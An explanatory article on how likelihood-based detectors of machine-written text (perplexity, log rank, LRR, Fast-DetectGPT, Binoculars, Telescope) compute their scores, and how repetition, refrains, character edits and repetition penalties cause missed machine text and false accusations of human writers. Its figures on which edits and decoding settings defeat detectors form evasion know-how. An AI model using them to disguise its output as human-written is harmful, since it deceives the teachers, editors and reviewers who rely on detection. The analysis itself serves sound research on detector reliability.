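# How repetition and ungrammatical wording mislead likelihood-based detectors of machine-written text

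## How likelihood-based detectors score a text

Schools, journals and publishers use software to judge, from a passage alone, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Most of this software is one of two types. A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples of human and machine text. A likelihood-based detector needs no such examples. It runs the passage through an existing language model, records the probability that the model assigns to each successive word, and labels the passage machine-written if the words are too predictable overall.

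A text's predictability depends on more than authorship. Whether a person or a machine wrote the text, a phrase is easy to predict the third time it occurs, and a misspelt word is hard to predict. Unusual characters and formulaic prose also affect the scores. Because of how likelihood-based detectors calculate their scores, these features cause them to miss machine text and misclassify human text as machine-written.

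### Tokens, surprisal and rank

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. A chatbot writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process. A detector computes the probabilities in the same way, but looks up the probability of each token that is already in the text. The probability of the token at position i is written pᵢ.

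The scoring model is the model that supplies the probabilities. It usually isn't the model that wrote the text, because the makers of closed models don't release the internals, so a detector has to use a different model instead. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) notes that this substitution weakens the signal.

The surprisal of a token with probability pᵢ is −ln pᵢ, measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 has 6.9. Surprisal is never negative and has no upper limit. The mean surprisal of a text is the average over all its tokens, and the mean log-likelihood is the same number with its sign reversed. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal. A perplexity of 10 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices among ten equally probable tokens.

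Detectors can also measure how expected a token is by its rank, which is its place when the candidates at that position are sorted from most to least probable. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) defines rank as one plus the number of tokens with a higher probability. Tokens with the same probability can have different ranks. A token with probability 0.05 may rank first where many continuations are plausible, or second where one candidate has probability 0.94. Most detectors take the logarithm of the rank, so that the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 500 to 1,000.

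### The assumption that machines pick probable tokens

All of these detectors assume that generators pick probable tokens more consistently than people do. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) gave the practical reason in *GLTR*: few systems drew from the full list of candidates, because fluent output seemed to require favouring the probable ones. The rest took the top token every time (greedy decoding), drew only from the few dozen most probable, or lowered the temperature, a setting that moves probability towards the top of the list. All these methods make improbable tokens rarer, and human writers use such tokens fairly often.

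GLTR itself was a tool for human readers. It coloured words green if they ranked in the top 10, yellow for the rest of the top 100, red for the rest of the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Gehrmann and colleagues compared 50 articles from each of three human and three machine sources. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, words ranked outside the top 100 were 2.41 times as common in human text as in machine text. In pairs of one human and one machine text, a classifier given the shares of the four colours ranked the two correctly about 87% of the time, compared with 71% for one given the average probability. The colours also raised the accuracy of 35 students from 54% to 72%.

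Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Fast-DetectGPT* that a model trained on many people's writing reproduces their collective habits, whereas one person writes to express a meaning in a particular situation, without especially favouring statistically likely words. Training also directly reduces mean surprisal, the quantity the method measures, so a model's own output tends to score low on it.

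The assumption that machine text has lower perplexity than human text holds fairly well on average, but with large exceptions. In *RAID*, a large benchmark for detectors, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) report a mean perplexity under the model LLaMA 7B of 9.09 for human text and 6.61 for machine text. ChatGPT's output averages only 3.39, but text from the open model MPT-30B, half of it generated under a setting that discourages repeated words, averages 14.0, well above the human figure. Under an older scoring model, GPT-2 XL, text from the two MPT models raises the machine average to 23.8, above the human average of 21.2.

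How well a detector works depends on which model generated the text, even when the detector scores the text with that same model, the best possible choice. In *DetectLLM*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) prompted seven models with the first 30 tokens of human texts and had each model score its own continuations. On news articles, the machine text had a higher mean log-likelihood than the human text in 89% of pairs for GPT-2 XL but only 57% for LLaMA-13B. On Wikipedia passages, LLaMA-13B's rate was 43%, below the 50% expected by chance.

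### One sentence scored four ways

The example below uses the sentence "The committee will publish its report on Friday", with invented probabilities and ranks. It assumes that each word is one token.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Rank | Log rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1 | 0 |
| committee | 0.005 | 5.30 | 30 | 3.40 |
| will | 0.10 | 2.30 | 3 | 1.10 |
| publish | 0.04 | 3.22 | 6 | 1.79 |
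| its | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| report | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2 | 0.69 |
| on | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Friday | 0.10 | 2.30 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Sum | | 19.11 | 48 | 8.37 |

The mean surprisal is 19.11 divided by eight, or 2.39, so the mean log-likelihood is −2.39 and the perplexity is 10.9. The mean log rank is 8.37 divided by eight, or 1.05.

The log-likelihood log-rank ratio (LRR), which Su and colleagues introduced, divides the first sum, surprisal, by the second, log rank: 19.11 / 8.37 = 2.28. A higher LRR suggests that a machine wrote the text, even though surprisal alone is lower in machine text. Su and colleagues suggest this may be because log rank separates the two kinds of text more sharply than log-likelihood does, so in predictable text the denominator shrinks faster than the numerator and the ratio rises. In their tests on Wikipedia passages, LRR ordered 89% of pairs correctly on average,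 against 81% for log rank and 76% for log-likelihood. LRR is undefined if every token in a text ranks first, because the denominator is then zero.

If the last word of the sentence is "horseback" instead, only the last row changes. In this example, "horseback" has probability 0.0001 (surprisal 9.21) and rank 1,500 (log rank 7.31). In the table below, n is the number of tokens and rᵢ is the rank of token i.

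| Score | Formula | "on Friday" | "on horseback" | Points to a machine when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood | (1/n) Σ ln pᵢ | −2.39 | −3.25 | higher |
| Perplexity | exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ) | 10.9 | 25.9 | lower |
| Mean rank | (1/n) Σ rᵢ | 6 | 193 | lower |
| Mean log rank | (1/n) Σ ln rᵢ | 1.05 | 1.79 | lower |
| LRR | −Σ ln pᵢ / Σ ln rᵢ | 2.28 | 1.82 | higher |

One odd word moves every score towards "human". It raises the mean rank so much that the other seven words barely affect it, which is the main argument for using the logarithm of rank. GLTR's colours change less. The first sentence has seven green words and one yellow, and the second has six green, one yellow and one purple.

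### Scores that allow for the context

All the scores so far treat a surprising token as evidence of a human author, wherever it occurs. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting difficulty the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the reply will be full of tokens that are improbable without the request, which the detector does not have. In the paper's example, GPT-4 wrote such a passage, and its perplexity was above the means for both human and machine text.

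The remedy is to ask how predictable the text is compared with how predictable it ought to be at that point. An early version, *DetectGPT* (2023), had a second model make small rewrites of the passage and checked whether they were less probable than the original, as they tend to be when a machine wrote it. This took around a hundred rewrites per passage. Fast-DetectGPT, the successor by Bao and colleagues, gets a comparable signal about 340 times faster, from the probability lists that the scoring model computes anyway:

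score = (L − μ) / σ

Here L is the observed log-likelihood of the text, Σ ln pᵢ. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood that would result from redrawing each token from the list of candidates at its position while the rest of the text stays as it is. A higher score suggests that a machine wrote the text. Bao and colleagues found scores around 3 for machine text and close to 0 for human text.

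Two invented positions show the effect of subtracting the expected log-probability. At the first, one candidate token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, so the expected log-probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.33. The likely token, at −0.11, is slightly above that value, and the unlikely one, at −2.30, is far below it. At the second position, 100 candidates are equally probable. Each has a log-probability of −4.61, which is also the expected value, so whichever token occurs adds nothing to L − μ. Plain log-likelihood would score that token at −4.61 and treat the low score as evidence of a human author.

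The subtraction also makes the assumption more exact. If a generator sampled from its full list without adjusting the probabilities, its text would score 0 on average when scored by the same model, because the observed and expected values would agree. A clearly positive score therefore requires either a generator that picks words from the top of the list more often than its unadjusted probabilities imply, or a scoring model whose probabilities differ from the generator's in a way that raises the score.

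Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, divides instead of subtracting as Fast-DetectGPT does. It uses two related models that share a vocabulary, a performer with probabilities pᴾ and an observer with probabilities pᴼ.

Binoculars score = mean of −ln pᴾ(xᵢ) / mean of hᵢ, where hᵢ = −Σᵥ pᴼ(v) ln pᴾ(v)

The numerator is the mean surprisal of the observed tokens xᵢ under the performer. The sum in hᵢ runs over every token v in the vocabulary and gives the cross-entropy between the models, which is the performer's average surprisal at a token drawn from the observer's list at that position. The ratio therefore compares how surprising the text's tokens are with how surprising a similar model's tokens would be. A lower score suggests that a machine wrote the text, and Hans and colleagues set the threshold at 0.901, using the models Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. The capybara passage scored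 0.73. Its numerator was high, but its denominator was higher because a text about a rodent astrophysicist has many plausible continuations at each step.

### Thresholds, false accusations and missed texts

A score becomes a verdict only when somebody picks a threshold, the value beyond which the detector flags a text. Two rates then describe its errors. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags; recall is the share of machine texts that it flags. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write them, for a score s that is higher for machine text and a threshold τ, as

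FPR = Pr(s ≥ τ | human author) and recall = Pr(s ≥ τ | machine author).

Moving the threshold raises or lowers recall and the false positive rate (FPR) together. A stricter threshold flags less human writing as machine-written but misses more machine text, so a recall figure is almost useless without the FPR at the same threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a detector without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a random machine text scores as more machine-like than a random human text. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value near 0 means that the detector usually scores human text as more machine-like. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.22 for a rank score on LLaMA text, because the sign of the score was not reversed. Reversing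 it gives 0.78.

AUROC is convenient for comparing methods but poor at predicting how a detector will affect people. Suppose that 2% of human texts score as more machine-like than every machine text, while the other 98% score as less machine-like than all of them. The AUROC is an excellent 0.98, but recall is zero at an FPR of 1%, because the threshold must fall among those 2% of human texts, above every machine text. Hans and colleagues observed a milder form of this in real detectors. Below an FPR of 1%, AUROC was often a poor guide to recall.

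A detector must operate at a low false positive rate (FPR) if its verdicts affect people. If 1,000 of 10,000 student essays are machine-written, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% FPR flags 900 machine essays and 450 human ones, so a third of the flagged essays were written by people. At an FPR of 0.1%, it would flag nine human essays. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) judge a false accusation in such settings to be far worse than a missed machine text. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution set the highest FPR it will tolerate, such as 0.5%, and derive the threshold from that.

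Some detectors cannot be set to a low false positive rate (FPR). In RAID's tests, Fast-DetectGPT could not get below an FPR of 0.88%, and the commercial detector ZeroGPT could not get below 16.9%. Binoculars did much better, and Hans and colleagues report that it caught over 90% of ChatGPT samples at an FPR of 0.01%. That rate, one text in 10,000, is hard to measure because it takes tens of thousands of human-written texts to see more than a handful of errors.

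A threshold's false positive rate (FPR) holds only for text that resembles the human text used to set it. Detectors flag some kinds of human writing more than others, so the FPR can average 1% and still be many times higher for one group of writers. *NormDetect* (2026) concludes that a deployed detector has to bound its false positives on every kind of human text.

### The RAID benchmark

Much of the evidence on how edits and generation settings affect detectors comes from RAID, which Dugan and colleagues built because most detector makers tested their tools on their own data under default settings. They took roughly 2,000 human documents from each of eight domains: news, Wikipedia, research abstracts, recipes, Reddit posts, poetry, books and reviews. For each document, they prompted 11 models to write a counterpart from the title alone. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, two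 versions each of Cohere, Mistral 7B and MPT-30B, and the chat version of LLaMA 2 70B.

The model either takes the most likely token each time or samples from its full list of tokens, with or without a repetition penalty, which makes tokens already used in the text less likely to recur. This gives four decoding settings, but only the open models have all four because the providers of the closed models offered no repetition penalty. After filtering, there were 509,014 machine texts and 14,971 human ones.

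Dugan and colleagues then made copies of the texts, edited in 11 ways. Four edits change characters (look-alike letters, invisible spaces, extra spaces, swapped capitals), and four change words (common misspellings, British spelling, missing articles, synonyms). The other three shuffle the digits in numbers, insert paragraph breaks, or paraphrase the text with another model. They applied each edit in only a small share of the possible places, so that a reader would not notice much. Including the edited copies, the collection has more than six million texts.

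The team set the threshold for each of 12 detectors so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts. The "accuracy" it reported is the share of machine texts caught, or recall at a 5% false positive rate (FPR). On unedited text, Binoculars reached 79.6%, Fast-DetectGPT 73.6% and GLTR 62.6%. Detection varied widely by model, with Binoculars catching 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts but 45.2% of those from the base version of MPT. Text produced by greedy decoding was easier to detect than text produced by random sampling, which fits the assumption that machine text favours probable tokens. A repetition penalty lowered detectors' accuracy by up to 38 points. Swapping in look-alike letters reduced Binoculars' accuracy to 37.7%, while misspellings lowered it by only 1.6 points.

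An FPR of 5% is suitable for comparing methods but, as the essay example shows, far too high for disciplinary use, which Dugan and colleagues oppose in any case. RAID is also limited by its age, since its newest generators date from 2023. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, took only human texts from RAID and generated new machine text with current models. Researchers still rely on RAID, though. Li and colleagues and Quaremba and colleagues evaluate on it, and so do La Cava and Tagarelli, who call it widely used in *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026). Its results are good evidence of how a given edit changes a given score, but weaker evidence of how often a detector will catch the output of a 2026 model.

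### Likelihood-based detectors in 2026

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars remain the standard baselines in research. *SPADE* (2026) runs both with the newer scoring models LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen3 alongside the original Falcon pair. Their performance depends heavily on the task. Quaremba and colleagues measured an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.95 for Binoculars on four of RAID's generators, but between 0.49 and 0.63 on a benchmark of specific writing tasks such as summarisation. Machine-rewritten text is even harder to detect. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts of scientific papers from before ChatGPT. At an FPR of 1%, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each missed more than two-thirds of every version's rewrites.

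Several commercial products are trained classifiers, which do much better than likelihood-based detectors on ordinary text. The research organisation Epoch AI puts Pangram and Originality.ai in this group. It says GPTZero relies on perplexity, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes GPTZero as a neural classifier trained end to end. On 495 human passages, Epoch AI found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero and 4% for Originality.ai. In tests by Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram's maker, Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human documents. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt, also caught 97% and flagged one human document. These low false positive rates (FPRs) apply to clear verdicts. On essays from before ChatGPT, *AI-written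 admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a much higher FPR for Pangram if a "mixed" label counts as an accusation. GPTZero's FPR rose only a little when "mixed" labels counted, but about tenfold when its less confident verdicts counted as well. Trained classifiers can also miss text from models they weren't trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own on each vendor's earlier models, and at an FPR of 1%, recall stayed above 85% for 18 of the 20 later versions but dropped to 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

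## Why repeated phrases look machine-written

When a phrase appears a second time in a text, the scoring model can usually predict it from the first occurrence. Most of its tokens then have a surprisal near zero and a rank of 1, which likelihood-based detectors treat as signs of machine writing.

### How a model copies earlier text

Most language models are transformers, whose attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some of these heads, called induction heads, continue sequences that have occurred before. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) defines an induction head as one that raises the probability of token B after token A if A was followed by B earlier in the text.

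Suppose a report mentions "the Harbour Licensing Board" and, a page later, reaches the words "the Harbour". An early layer of the model has marked every position with the token just before it. At the second "Harbour", the induction head matches the current token against these marks and finds the first "Licensing". It copies that token's identity forward, which makes "Licensing" more probable as the next token. Once "Licensing" has occurred again, the same steps raise the probability of "Board". The head uses marks from an earlier layer, so a model normally needs at least two layers to do this.

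To find induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues feed a model 50 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so the model can predict the second half only by copying from the first. A head scores highly if, throughout the second half, it attends mostly to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence.

Models learn to copy because copying helps them predict human text. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models from scratch and varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. A larger share produced stronger induction heads, and at a share of 30% none formed. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that across 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a token had already occurred in a stretch of 1,024 tokens, the more likely it was to occur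 again. A scoring model that gives a repeated phrase a high probability is therefore predicting human writing well, and the detector is wrong to count that probability as evidence of a machine.

Induction heads are only part of the mechanism. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) found a small number of neurons in four models whose activity grows as a repetition continues. Switching them off removed the repetition from about a quarter of repetitive outputs, or about a third under the best settings. They did not determine what caused the rest. In two of the three models where they compared the two mechanisms, the neurons were in different layers from the induction heads.

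### How fast the probability rises

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, repeated single sentences up to 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. They used 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 made of random tokens. In the first repeat, more than 90% of tokens had a higher probability than in the original. The average probability kept rising with almost every copy until it levelled off, a pattern they call self-reinforcement. The effect was stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Probabilities rose faster in the book and Wikipedia sentences than in the random ones, and reached a high level after a few repeats.

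In an example from Yan and colleagues, LLaMA-7B is given the sentence "Answer is A" repeatedly. The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rises from 0.03 to nearly 1, so its surprisal falls from 3.5 nats to almost zero. Yan and colleagues then repeated sentences ten times in OPT and LLaMA models with 125 million to 65 billion parameters, and the probability rose sharply in all of them. Even sequences of random words approached a probability of 1, whereas Xu and colleagues had found a weaker effect for these. Yan and colleagues suspect that their larger models and far larger training data explain the difference. Their result is the better guide to current detectors, which use scoring models with billions of parameters.

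Wording can become more probable even when only part of a sentence repeats. Yan and colleagues also kept two tokens of a sentence fixed and replaced all the others with new random ones at each repeat. Within several repeats, the probability of the second fixed token rose from about 0 to 0.4 if the two were adjacent, and to about 0.2 if other tokens stood between them. The number of tokens in between made little difference. Fixing four tokens instead of two strengthened the effect. Form letters and product listings also have fixed wording around details that change.

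### A worked example

Suppose a passage has a mean surprisal of 2.5 nats and a mean log rank of 1.2. Suppose the writer then repeats it word for word, and every token in the second copy has a surprisal of 0.05 nats (a probability of about 0.95) and ranks first, so its log rank is 0.

The two copies are equally long, so the mean surprisal of the whole text is (2.5 + 0.05) / 2 = 1.275. Repeating the passage once therefore lowers its perplexity from 12.2, which is above the average for human text in the RAID benchmark, to 3.6, just above the average for ChatGPT text. The mean log rank halves to 0.6.

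LRR behaves differently because repetition shrinks both parts of the fraction. It is 2.5 / 1.2 = 2.08 before the repeat and 1.275 / 0.6 = 2.13 after it. Further copies make the contrast starker:

| Copies of the passage | Mean surprisal | Perplexity | Mean log rank | LRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 12.2 | 1.20 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 3.6 | 0.60 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.9 | 0.30 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 2.46 |

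Repetition still pushes LRR towards "machine". LRR divides the sum of surprisals by the sum of log ranks. A copied token that ranks first adds a little to the sum of surprisals and nothing to the sum of log ranks, so the ratio rises.

Real documents seldom repeat whole passages, but shorter repeats also have a large effect. Suppose a 240-token song has a 30-token refrain that occurs four times. Three of the refrains are copies, and if their 90 tokens have a mean surprisal of 0.05 nats and the other 150 have a mean of 2.5, the mean for the whole song is 1.58. That gives a perplexity of 4.9, which is below RAID's average for machine text.

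### Scores that compare observed with expected surprisal

Repetition should also have little effect on Binoculars, because its score is a ratio too. If both of its models give the copied tokens a probability near 1, the second copy adds almost nothing to the numerator or denominator, so the score barely changes.

A word-for-word repeat can look machine-written even when the model gives each copied token a probability of 0.95. The other 5% goes to tokens that would be very surprising if they occurred, which raises the expected surprisal well above the copied token's 0.05 nats. Because the copied token occurs every time, the text looks more predictable than the model's probabilities imply, which Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT treat as a sign of machine text.

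The table below gives the scores, again derived, after one repeat at three levels of certainty. The calculation assumes a 200-token passage that starts with a Binoculars score of 1.00 and a Fast-DetectGPT score of 0, both typical of human text. It also assumes that all the models make the same predictions and spread the leftover probability evenly over 100 other tokens, and that the log-probabilities in the first copy have a variance of 4 per token.

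| Probability of each copied token | LRR | Binoculars score | Fast-DetectGPT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeat | 2.08 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 2.08 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 2.09 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 2.13 | 0.87 | 2.1 |

When the model gives the repeated tokens a probability of 0.999, the ratio scores hardly change. At 0.95, the value in the worked example, the Binoculars score falls below its threshold of 0.901 and the detector flags the human-written text. If the remaining 5% went to one alternative token instead of being split among 100, the score would be 0.94 and the detector would not flag the text.

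Even where the score holds steady, the text contains less evidence than its length suggests. The 400 tokens of the doubled passage carry about as much information on authorship as the first 200 did. This matters because detectors need enough text to work with, and Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars caught more machine text as documents grew longer. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, measured where the evidence lies within a text. They compared news articles by people with LLaMA3-8B's continuations of their openings, using GPT-J as the scoring model. Human and machine writing differed by 1.59 in mean log rank among the least probable 15% of tokens in each text, but by only 0.45 at high-probability tokens. Guo and colleagues call this problem boilerplate dominance, meaning that predictable wording common to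 people and machines outweighs the few tokens that distinguish them. A verbatim repeat consists almost entirely of predictable tokens.

### Evidence from famous texts

A direct test of this derivation would score the same human passages with and without an added repeat. The famous texts that Hans and colleagues ran through Binoculars offer a rougher check, because they reported both halves of the ratio:

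| Text | Mean surprisal | Mean cross-entropy | Binoculars score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | human |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | human |

The last two are songs by Bob Dylan. "Blowin' in the Wind" has a refrain after every verse and a perplexity of about 3, so a detector that used perplexity alone would probably flag it. The other song was never released and has a perplexity of about 27. The ratio differs much less between the two songs, because the cross-entropy falls along with the surprisal. Binoculars classifies both correctly, though "Blowin' in the Wind" is only 0.02 from the threshold. It mistakes Martin Luther King's speech, which keeps repeating its title phrase, for machine-written text.

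All of this fits the derivation, but memorization could also explain it. The scoring models have seen the Constitution, the speech and the famous song many times in training and can predict much of the wording the first time it appears in the text. Hans and colleagues attribute the low scores to this memorization. Comparing the two songs can't separate the effect of the refrain from the effect of fame.

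### Refrains, boilerplate and recipes

The same distinction applies to everyday documents. A standard clause in a contract may occur only once in that contract but thousands of times in the scoring model's training data. The contract then contains no earlier copy for induction heads to match, and the clause is predictable because the model learned it in training. But a defined term such as "the Receiving Party" becomes predictable within the document after a few uses. Templates combine both effects because much of their wording is standard and they repeat the same headings for every item. Recipes also repeat words, naming their ingredients in a list and again in the method.

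*NormDetect* (2026) counted false positives in some of these kinds of writing. It set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% across eight kinds of human text combined, then checked the threshold on 1,000 new texts of most kinds. In poetry, where one false positive was expected, Binoculars flagged three texts and Fast-DetectGPT flagged eight. In recipes, Binoculars flagged none and Fast-DetectGPT flagged two. DivEye, a trained detector that uses surprisal statistics, had 12 false positives, and eight of them were recipes.

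Fast-DetectGPT's higher count in poetry is consistent with the derivation, in which refrains affect it more than they affect Binoculars. But nobody sorted the poems by whether they had refrains, the models may have memorized some of them, and the counts are small. They show that Binoculars classifies most of the poems and recipes correctly at this threshold, but they don't include a separate error rate for highly repetitive human texts, and that rate could be much higher.

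Repetitive human writing can also make a detector miss more machine texts. If a few human texts in the calibration set have very low surprisal, the threshold must be stricter to avoid flagging them, which lowers recall. In the same experiments, with Falcon-7B as the scoring model, mean log-likelihood caught 14.5% of machine texts, while Binoculars caught 41.3%. Repetition is one of several reasons for the gap, since any predictable human text affects the threshold in the same way.

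### Machine text that loops

Language models can also get stuck repeating themselves, especially under greedy decoding. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model writing an article about a lunar crater produces one sentence about the crater's location and then repeats it until the output ends. This happens through self-reinforcement. Greedy decoding produces probable sentences, whose probability rises fastest once they recur. Each repeat makes the next one more probable, and soon every token of the sentence is the top candidate at its position. Sampling can break the loop because it sometimes picks a different token.

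Loops make machine text easier for any detector based on surprisal alone to catch. *Low Perplexity is Repetition* measured the effect in ELF, a model that refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token. Removing the repetition from one version's output raised its perplexity from 19.5 to 27.7, an increase of 0.35 nats in mean surprisal. The smallest version of ELF had the lowest perplexity because it repeated itself most.

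Here the detector's label is correct, but for a poor reason, since it would label a human refrain the same way. The loop itself is much better evidence of machine writing. Xu and colleagues found that sentences repeated back to back made up only 0.02% of the text in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Scores such as LRR and Binoculars largely cancel out the effect of a loop that the model predicts confidently, so they make little use of this evidence, but a simple count of repeated phrases would detect it. Developers often suppress loops with a repetition penalty, which raises surprisal, whereas loops lower it.

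### Telescope

One recent detector uses repetition in an entirely different way. Nassif and Cooper (2026), in *Telescope*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, score how probable it would be for each token to occur twice in a row:

Telescope score = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

The formula uses the probability that the next token is xᵢ again, with xᵢ already in the context, whereas ordinary surprisal uses the probability of xᵢ given only the tokens before it. In the sentence "The committee will publish its report", it uses the probability that another "committee" follows "The committee". The text almost never contains these doubled tokens. A high score means that the scoring model assigns them very low probabilities, and it is a sign that a machine wrote the text.

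Nassif and Cooper hypothesize that language models learn very early in training to avoid immediate repeats, and that this tendency persists after it stops being useful. They call it a vestigial heuristic. Text written by a model should show traces of it, so another model with the same tendency should give immediate repeats an even lower probability in machine text than in human text. The hypothesis is compatible with induction heads, which promote the token that came after a word the last time it appeared. When "committee" recurs, they promote whatever followed the earlier "committee", not a second "committee".

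Nassif and Cooper offer three pieces of evidence. When they scored text from successive training stages of the model Pythia-2.8B, the Telescope score rose steeply early on and then levelled off. When they cut the context to only the last token, Telescope's AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.897, while that of ordinary perplexity fell further, from 0.991 to 0.761. Telescope's signal is therefore mostly local. Using a small model, SmolLM-360M, they also separated the human from the machine-written texts in the model's own training data with an AUROC of 0.996. The first two results are consistent with the hypothesis, but also with other local habits that models acquire early. The third is evidence against memorization as the source of the signal, since the model had trained on both kinds of text.

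In tests of five methods on 15 datasets, with results averaged over 12 scoring models, Telescope had the highest AUROC on seven datasets. Its best result was 0.9998, on a dataset of writing by non-native English speakers and GPT-4o mini rewrites, where Binoculars had 0.80. On ChatGPT news articles, Telescope had the lowest AUROC of the five, 0.90. The averaging understates how well Binoculars performs with well-chosen models. Binoculars averaged between 0.88 and 0.99 on ChatGPT's essays, news and stories, but Hans and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.00 on all three with their pair of Falcon models.

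Nassif and Cooper name poetry, some news and other formulaic genres as weak points. In their tests, prompts designed to make the generator repeat words lowered AUROC only from 0.9999 to 0.996. But a short calculation suggests that verbatim repetition in a human text would raise the Telescope score. Suppose that the probability of the correct next token is 0.2 in the first copy of a passage and 0.95 in the second. The total probability of all other tokens, including an immediate repeat of the current one, then falls from 0.8 to 0.05. If their probabilities all shrink in proportion, the surprisal of an immediate repeat rises by ln 16, or about 2.8 nats, and the human text looks more machine-written.

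*NormDetect* later reported much less favourable results for Telescope. At an FPR of 0.1%, Telescope caught one of 600 machine texts from RAID with Falcon-7B as the scoring model, and at most two with the newer Gemma-4-12B. Most of the texts had been deliberately edited, but plain log-likelihood still caught 87 of the 600 with Falcon-7B. Nassif and Cooper's published results don't rule out such low recall, because neither of their measures shows recall at a low FPR. They reported AUROCs and F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written.

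## Machine text generated with a repetition penalty

Greedy decoding makes language models loop, and with random sampling they sometimes pick wrong answers. In an example from *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), a well-trained model asked for the capital of Australia gives most of the probability to Canberra, but sampling will sometimes draw Melbourne or Sydney. The paper introduced the repetition penalty so that a generator could nearly always take the top token without looping. The penalty breaks loops by making tokens the model has already used less likely, but this also pushes the generator towards improbable tokens, so its text looks more human to a likelihood-based detector.

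### How the penalty works

A language model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. Keskar and colleagues divide the logits of used tokens by a penalty θ before this step:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ / (T θᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / (T θⱼ))

Here xᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. The penalty θᵢ equals θ if the generated text already contains token i, and 1 if it doesn't. A penalty of 1 has no effect. Keskar and colleagues found that a θ of about 1.2 worked well with greedy decoding.

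Suppose there are three candidates, the text already contains the first, and T is 1. A penalty of 1.2 lowers the first logit from 5 to 4.17 and leaves the others unchanged.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability without penalty | Probability with penalty | Surprisal without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (used) | 5 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Second | 4 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| Third | 3 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 2.41 |

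Suppose the scoring model is the same model without the penalty. The expected surprisal under this model is 0.83 nats at this position, but tokens sampled from the penalized generator average 1.09 nats (both calculated before rounding). If the whole text were like this, its Binoculars score would be 1.09 / 0.83 = 1.31. Human text typically scores around 1, so the penalty has moved this text above the human range, while ordinary machine text falls below it.

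*MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, describes two related settings. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token already used, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each time a token has appeared. In the example, a presence penalty of 1 gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16 and a mean surprisal of 1.14 nats, so it affects a detector in much the same way as a repetition penalty.

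### Why a small penalty can have a large effect

Dividing by θ lowers a large logit more than a small one. In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) measured the logit of the top token in five open models, and in four of them the median was between 13 and 25. A penalty of 1.05 takes 0.95 off a logit of 20, more than a penalty of 1.2 takes off a logit of 5.

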